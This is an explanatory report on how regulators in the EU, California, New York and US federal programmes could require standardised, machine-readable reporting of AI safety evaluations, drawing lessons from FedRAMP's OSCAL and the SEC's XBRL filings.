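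The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, a developer sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. If the developer of M, the model in the earlier examples, had signed the code, and the type C requests concerned a systemic risk, such as help with nerve agents, its report would have to describe each version of M on sale and how the versions' safeguards differ, and include the system prompt. It would also need all the relevant test results, with an explanation of how the developer ran and scored the tests and how the scores compare across versions and settings. A developer that tested M only on its chat website would have trouble writing the part on testing.

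The report must also include at least five random input-output samples from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these to see what the requests and M's refusals look like, but not to check the compliance rate. If M complied with 1% of requests, five random answers would include a compliant one only about 5% of the time (1 − 0.99^5). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but it would need about 300 answers, as in the earlier calculation.

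The developer also has to justify in the report why it accepts the remaining risks, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This amounts to a short safety case in prose. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report at least every six months, with a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes.

A developer can deliver all this through a public link or a secure channel. The code specifies the contents in some detail but not the file type or field names, so one developer could comply with a 200-page PDF and another with a folder of spreadsheets.

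The EU has a standard form for part of the documentation. The code's transparency chapter comes with a PDF that the Commission describes as a "user-friendly Model Documentation Form" (quoted by the law firm Sidley Austin). But that chapter covers general facts about a model, such as its architecture, licence and training data. The European Commission (2025) places the documentation of evaluations under the safety chapter, which has no such form.

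The code's rules on serious incidents are closer to a schema. Developers must report, among other things, the incident's start and end dates, the harm, the model involved and the chain of events. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure caused by the model, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A program could easily check the dates and the deadline, but the chain of events would still be a paragraph of text.

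### What the EU changed in 2026

The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the documentation for these systems to give the system's version and how it relates to previous versions. The text from the European Union (2024) also requires test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Those signatures would be the weakest kind of attestation, but they would show who vouched for the results.

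The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The recitals give late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as the reasons. The delay did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

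The same regulation removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for the plans that developers make to monitor high-risk systems after release. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by September 2027, which lawmakers say gives developers more flexibility. But smaller companies that want to file simplified documentation for a high-risk system will have to use a form from the Commission, and the bodies that certify such systems will have to accept it.

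The regulation now also lets national authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documents in a "machine-readable format" from the authorities that supervise AI products. But it doesn't name a format or list any fields. If M's score is in the middle of a paragraph, converting the document to another file type won't turn the score into a record that programs can compare.

### California and New York

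The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, is less demanding. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing their approach to safety, including how they incorporate national and international standards. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries cover models that the public may never see, which collections of published results omit.

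The law requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). If type C is ordinary requests for help with illegal drugs, M's results probably fall outside that definition, and its developer could leave them out. If type C is requests about nerve agents, the developer has to explain its approach, but it can choose the test, the judge and the level of detail. The committee calls this a "very light-touch approach".

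New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that its broad obligations lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments that she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law. They lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. They also replaced a threshold based on computing power with one based on revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days. They will also have to file disclosures with the state and publish detailed documents on risk management, according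 to the law firm Davis Polk.

New York may still be the most likely of the three to adopt a common format. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new office can write its own rules. Without waiting for the legislature, it could perhaps require every filing to include the number of requests and the system prompt. The office is also part of a department that supervises banks and insurers, and financial regulators have long experience with standardised filings.

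Federal agencies could challenge both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered them to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A developer might therefore hesitate to build software for a New York form that a court could strike down.

The laws overlap enough to make a shared document possible. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample text for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. It gives developers common headings, but the text under them is prose.

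### Filling in one record from two reports

Developers already publish much of what these laws require, so a useful way to test a common format is to see how much of it can be filled in from their current reports. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* both report how often a model withstood attempts to get harmful help. The table puts their figures into the fields of an Every Eval Ever record, the format described earlier for evaluation results.

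| Field | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fable 5.1 | Astra |
| Evaluator's relationship to the model | First party | First party |
| Dataset | Harmful requests from 16 policy areas, in seven languages | "Our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations" |
| Metric | Share of answers that did not facilitate harm | Share of requests refused |
| Lower is better? | No | No |
| Score | 0.9467 (API) and 0.9953 (claude.ai) | 0.915 |

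The scores measure different things, although both are numbers between 0 and 1 and higher is better. Anthropic's requests cover many subjects, while OpenAI's test consists of jailbreaks about cyberattacks. The metrics also differ, because an answer can avoid facilitating harm without being a refusal. A program could detect that the datasets and metrics have different names and leave the two models unranked. That would be an improvement on a news article that put 99.53% next to 91.5%.

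The EU code's prose rule requires developers to report the system prompt, but the format doesn't, so the difference between Fable 5.1's two setups would have to go in a free-form field.

The remaining fields are often harder to fill, because published results usually omit basic settings such as temperature. Developers' reports to the AI Office may contain some of the missing information, but the public mostly can't read those reports.

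### Standards that describe processes

European lawmakers expect technical standards to supply the details the AI Act leaves out. Regulators presume that a developer who follows a "harmonised" European standard complies with the duties the standard covers. Developers of the most capable models may rely on the code of practice until such a standard exists, as Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* explains.

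The standards are late. AI Governance Weekly (2026), a newsletter, reported in August that one of them, prEN 18286, was still a draft under public enquiry. That standard covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, so it is unlikely to define a file format for test results. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the purpose of the European standards as turning legal requirements into "concrete processes and workflows". The new deadlines should give companies time to read the standards before the rules apply, but they are fixed, and the standards could be late again.

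ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard in this area, similarly sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets them. The auditor checks, for example, that the company has a procedure for assessing risks. M's developer could pass with an excellent procedure even if its set of 300 requests was poor.

AI Governance Weekly also lists a US programme, started by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to test, benchmark and validate AI systems. NIST includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), one of the outside evaluators mentioned earlier. If several developers used the same NIST tests, their results would be much easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide how developers report them. NIST has a machine-readable format for security compliance, OSCAL, but designed it for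 computer systems in general.

### Proposals that would create more demand

In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary programme to test advanced models before release and invited Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to take part. According to AI Governance Weekly, it hasn't published binding criteria, passing thresholds or consequences for companies that decline. The newsletter argues that the programme will succeed only if it produces a public record of what the testers examined, which results caused concern and how the company responded. The programme doesn't require anyone to publish such a record, although the three items would fit in a short file.

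In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Such a law would create the incentive that Every Eval Ever lacks. To find out why M gave no harmful answers in the developer's test but nine in another, an outside tester would need the settings of both tests. A regulator dealing with several companies would want those settings in the same format.

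The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is weaker. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported that month. The alerts may be a good place to start, because the EU code already lists what an incident report should contain, and companies can use that list without revealing their test questions.

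### The objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The phrase means that an industry's leading companies shape its regulation to suit themselves, for example with rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The laws spare smaller companies some of this cost. California and New York limit their heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU code lets smaller companies give less detail.

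Revenue thresholds don't determine who designs the form, though. A large developer that helped choose the required tests could favour ones its own models do well on. VNN-COMP has a similar problem, since its winning team proposed seven of the benchmarks. A regulator could reduce the risk by inviting proposals from many groups and publishing its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

Another objection is that AI tests are too immature to put into law. If a 2025 law had required developers to report scores on SWE-bench Verified, it would have been out of date by February 2026, when OpenAI dropped that benchmark over contamination. Developers would still have had to report the scores, and might have tried to raise them.

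A law can avoid this by specifying what developers must disclose about a test without specifying the test. For any test of harmful requests, for example, it could require developers to report the number of requests, the number of attempts at each, the system prompt and the judge's instructions. The EU code does roughly this in prose, and it also requires developers to update their reports if new findings seriously undermine the validity of their tests.

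Required fields can go out of date too. A form designed for chatbots in 2023 might have had no place for an agent's tools or time limits, which now strongly affect results. Regulators would have to revise the form every year or two, but European lawmakers have just decided to adopt common rules for filings "only where strictly necessary".

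## What happened when regulators required machine-readable filings?

Two US cases suggest that companies file in a machine-readable format when a regulator requires it, and rarely otherwise. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring tagged company accounts in 2009, and public companies supplied them, though with many errors at first. FedRAMP, the government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, encouraged the use of a format called OSCAL for years without requiring it, and in 2025 nobody used it to apply for certification.

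### One security rule in OSCAL

OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language), developed by the US standards agency NIST, describes security controls, which are rules such as "lock an account after too many failed logins". *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025) divides it into three layers, with seven kinds of file in total. The table shows the login rule in each kind.

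| Layer | File | What it could hold for the login rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Catalog | Lock an account after N failed logins in a row |
| Control | Profile | For this type of service, N is 3 |
| Implementation | Component definition | The login software can lock accounts |
| Implementation | System security plan | This service locks accounts after 3 failures |
| Assessment | Assessment plan | Enter a wrong password four times |
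| Assessment | Assessment results | The account stayed open, so the rule is not satisfied |
| Assessment | Plan of action and milestones | Correct the setting by 1 March |

Each rule has an identifier, so a program can trace a failed test to the rule and the planned repair, and can list every untested rule. But the descriptions are mostly English sentences, so a program can't check whether an assessor who entered "satisfied" actually ran the test, such as entering a wrong password four times.

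Iorga and Nguyen, who work at NIST, are enthusiastic about OSCAL. They compare it to the shipping container, describe its international adoption as rapid, and name Google, IBM, Amazon's cloud business and the governments of Australia and Singapore among its supporters. They promise faster and cheaper audits but give no figures for users or savings. They say little about obstacles, noting only that OSCAL depends on other people's software to write and process the files.

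### A hundred certifications and no OSCAL files

A company that applies to FedRAMP must describe its security in a system security plan, typically a Word document of about 300 pages. In a presentation to software developers, FedRAMP (2024) said that reviewers repeatedly send plans back for correction, and that each round takes months. FedRAMP was building software to check OSCAL plans automatically, so that companies could find gaps before reviewers did.

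According to the OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), NIST released version 1.0 of OSCAL in 2021, and FedRAMP received its first submissions in the format in 2022. FedRAMP made a "fresh start" with OSCAL in 2024, then stopped all work on it in 2025, when it introduced a faster certification process called 20x. In January 2026, FedRAMP reported that it had processed more than 100 certifications the previous year under its older process, Rev5, without receiving any OSCAL submissions. The first 20x pilot required some kind of machine-readable material, but none of its formal participants chose OSCAL.

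FedRAMP blames a "chicken or the egg problem". Agencies had no OSCAL files, so they had little reason to get software to read them, and companies had little reason to write files that no agency could read. When the OSCAL Foundation (2026), an industry group that promotes the format, asked agencies what they wanted, most preferred to wait and see what industry developed.

The Foundation also collected complaints, which it is unlikely to have exaggerated because it wants OSCAL to succeed. The most common complaint was that the format is too complex. Users also found it very hard to adopt all at once, and there were few tools to help. They liked its flexibility, but it lets two companies describe the same security measure in different valid ways, which makes their plans hard to compare.

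In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed requiring new Rev5 applications to be machine-readable from 30 September 2026. Existing services that hadn't switched a year later would lose their certification. Companies wouldn't have to use OSCAL. Any five certified providers could agree on another public format and ask FedRAMP to approve it, and FedRAMP would drop any format that no provider adopted within a year.

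Most commenters objected to the complexity, and nearly all wanted more time. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026), published that March, pushed the deadlines into 2027 and limited the full requirement to Class D, the highest security level. Other Rev5 services could file most of their material as lightly structured text. FedRAMP also declined to build any software for companies, because this would have taken several years and at least three to five times its budget.

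That left the work to industry, and the OSCAL Foundation took up some of it. For a company that already has a plan in Word, the foundation's quickest route is to move the text into OSCAL fields largely unchanged and reorganise it later. This is a sensible way to start, but a reviewer will find the same prose in the new file. NIST had a similar worry in 1990, when it reviewed federal agencies' security plans and couldn't tell whether they were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement".

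### What FedRAMP requires now

The final rules came out in June 2026. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) replaces the system security plan with a record that companies must supply in both a human-readable form and the data format JSON. The JSON follows FedRAMP's own schema instead of OSCAL. However, agencies' compliance software has had to read and write both FedRAMP's format and OSCAL since 4 July 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026).

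The remaining dates come from that page on the record and from FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines*. Class A, the pilot level, doesn't need the record.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2026 | New 20x applicants must supply the record |
| 1 January 2027 | New Rev5 applicants must supply it |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Existing Rev5 services must have it, with a grace period until their next independent assessment |
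| 1 February 2028 | All grace periods end, and services that don't follow the rules lose their certification |

In the schema version dated 24 June 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026), most of the important fields hold free text. The schema also mistakenly places the description of what each entry must contain one level too deep in the file, where an ordinary validator ignores it. A company could therefore pass validation by supplying the mandatory link to its overview and putting the single word "hello" in the list of requirements.

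The schema and the written rule also differ. The rule lets a company mark a security control as "planned" or "not applicable", but the schema permits neither value, and it includes "not implemented", which the rule lacks. The FedRAMP (2026) change log records corrections to the schemas on 14 July, which may have fixed some of these problems, and a browser-based validator the next day. Three weeks is quick compared with SMT-LIB, which got its reference checker after 16 years. But finding such faults requires testing the schema with bad files, and a company whose file passes has no reason to complain.

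The more promising change is in 20x, where companies also have to file measurements. For Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, the record must include daily figures for up to a year where they exist. A company might report the share of its staff accounts that require a second login step. If that share dropped from 100% to 60% for a week in March, an official could see the drop in the daily figures but not in a written plan, which would still describe the policy.

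FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set 31 August 2026 as the opening date for Class C applications, and the first full certificate followed about nine weeks later. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that it went to Perplexity, an AI company. The certificate concerns the security of Perplexity's cloud service, not the safety of its AI's answers. One certificate is too few to show whether agencies use the daily figures or just file them.

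### Company accounts since 2009

The SEC has required machine-readable filings for longer. Its format, XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), attaches a tag to each number in a company's accounts. The tags come from a shared dictionary, called a taxonomy, and the file also gives each number's currency and period. A program can then collect the revenue of every listed company without anyone retyping it.

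The SEC began requiring machine-readable filings from about 500 of the largest companies in 2009 and extended the rule to the smallest in 2011. A company that didn't file the tagged data lost access to a short form for selling new securities, which saves a good deal of time and money. The SEC was less strict about quality. For the first years it limited companies' legal liability for mistakes in the tagged data, and it has never required auditors to check the tags.

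In *Does It Add Up?*, Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues (2010) recalculated the totals in 400 quarterly filings from the first round, using the tagged numbers. A quarter of the filings had errors, mostly because companies misunderstood which numbers should be positive. Suppose a company takes in $100 million and spends $30 million on equipment. Its printed accounts show the spending in brackets, as a negative number, so an employee enters −30. But the tag already means "payments", so a program subtracts −30 from 100 and gets 130 instead of 70.

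People who read the printed accounts saw the correct figure, because companies filed the tagged data as a separate document. Starting in 2019, the SEC reduced this problem by phasing in a version of XBRL that puts the tags inside the document people read.

Custom tags were harder to deal with. A company may create its own tag if the taxonomy has no suitable one, and some businesses have unusual items to report. But *Flex or Break?* (2011), a later study by Debreceny and others, found that 40% of the custom tags in a sample of early filings were unnecessary because the taxonomy already had an equivalent. If one company tags its sales as "Revenues" and another invents "SalesToCustomers", both files are valid, but a program can't compare them until somebody decides that the two tags mean the same thing. The free-form fields in Every Eval Ever, the format for AI evaluation results, could cause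 the same problem.

The cost to companies fell with practice. A survey of small listed companies by the American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' association, found an average cost of $5,476 a year in 2017, down from about $10,000 in 2014. The association helped create XBRL and had an interest in showing it was cheap, but the fall is plausible because software suppliers had by then been competing for this business for several years.

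The benefits were slower to appear. Harris and Morsfield of Columbia University reported in 2012 that fewer than 10% of the investors they surveyed used the data. In *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate* (2014), Blankespoor, Miller and White compared companies that had just started filing in XBRL with companies that didn't have to yet. The gap between buying and selling prices widened when the new filers published their annual reports, whereas it should have narrowed if the data had helped ordinary investors. One possible reason is that large investors had the software to use the data and small ones didn't, so small investors became warier of trading. The study covers only the first year, when the data were at their worst.

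The SEC's staff now use the tagged data to compare companies with their competitors and to choose filings for a closer look, which would take far too long with ordinary documents. So XBRL changed supervision, but only after several years of filings. By then people had also begun to clean up the data. The SEC wrote to companies about common faults, and XBRL US, an industry consortium, published free tests that flag suspicious entries, such as a negative value for something that can't be negative.

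When the SEC required machine-readable filings, US accounting rules already defined terms such as "revenue", and auditors had applied those definitions for decades. Most tags in the taxonomy could therefore use an existing definition. FedRAMP lacked this advantage, and an AI regulator would lack it too, because nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful answer.

### OSCAL for AI systems

Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, propose using OSCAL for the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. They add 16 properties to it. Some tell a program what to measure and what to do if the result is bad, and others link the check to a risk, a policy or a reason for the chosen limit. For M, the chatbot in the earlier examples, part of a control could look like this:

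```
- name: metric_key
  value: harmful_compliance_rate
- name: operator
  value: "<"
- name: threshold
  value: "0.01"
- name: enforcement_mode
  value: block
- name: threshold_justification
  value: "Safety board decision, May 2026"
```

Software would measure M's compliance rate and stop the process if it was 1% or more. The last property is a good idea because it requires the developer to state who decided that 1% was low enough. But none of the 16 properties records the number of requests, the system prompt or the judge.

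In the proposed system, a compliance officer writes the controls and a developer adds a few lines to the training program. While the program runs, seven monitoring tools record details such as hashes of the data and model, software versions and hardware. The system then writes an OSCAL results file and adds each failure to a plan of action. The company gets this evidence as a by-product of training, so the evidence can't be six months older than the model.

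The main trial was a simple credit-scoring model, built on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants.

| Stage | Check | Result | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Size of the smaller class relative to the larger | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Ratio between the sexes | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Ratio between age groups | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
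| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Gap between the sexes in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The system detected the age problem and opened an item for it in the plan of action. The researchers had corrected the model only for gender and left age for a later round, before any release.

The 0.80 limit comes from the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline under which one group's success rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. The paper's table gives the ratio between the sexes as 0.818, which passes. Its text gives 0.787, which would fail, based on rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. Those rates exactly match the shares of women and men whom the dataset labels as bad credit risks (109 of 310 and 191 of 690). The four-fifths rule compares favourable outcomes. The shares labelled as good risks are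 64.84% of women and 72.32% of men, which give a ratio of 0.90, well above the limit.

So there are three possible values for the same number, and OSCAL's schema would accept any of them. The example control names the measure, "disparate impact", but not the outcome to count. Early XBRL filings had the same kind of mistake with positive and negative numbers, and in both cases a person found it by redoing the arithmetic.

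The other trial used a ready-made model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The system produced 37 results, split by patients' age and gender, but the paper doesn't report the scores. The trial shows little more than that the software can run alongside a very different kind of model.

Files from the system passed NIST's schema check. No regulator or outside auditor used them, and Cilla Ugarte and colleagues acknowledge that official recognition would be a separate step. Ugarte founded the company that develops the software. The researchers leave language models for future work, and their proposal does not cover the most capable general-purpose models.

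One of the paper's reasons for choosing OSCAL is that FedRAMP has already adopted it. The paper even says that FedRAMP mandates OSCAL for every cloud authorisation, but FedRAMP counted zero OSCAL submissions in 2025. The paper's other reasons are stronger. NIST maintains both OSCAL and a widely used framework for AI risks, so it could join the two. A single OSCAL file can also refer to several laws, so a bank would not have to document the same check three times.

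The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, released a bundle of AI controls in 2026. In OSCAL's terms, a set of controls belongs in a catalog. Companies can share the catalog instead of each writing their own, but it contains no results for any AI system, so a regulator can't tell from it whether a system is safe.

For now, no government agency reads the files from either project. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues expected the EU's high-risk rules to apply to companies from August 2026, but lawmakers have since postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, European authorities have about as little reason to buy software for these files as US agencies had to buy it for OSCAL in 2025.
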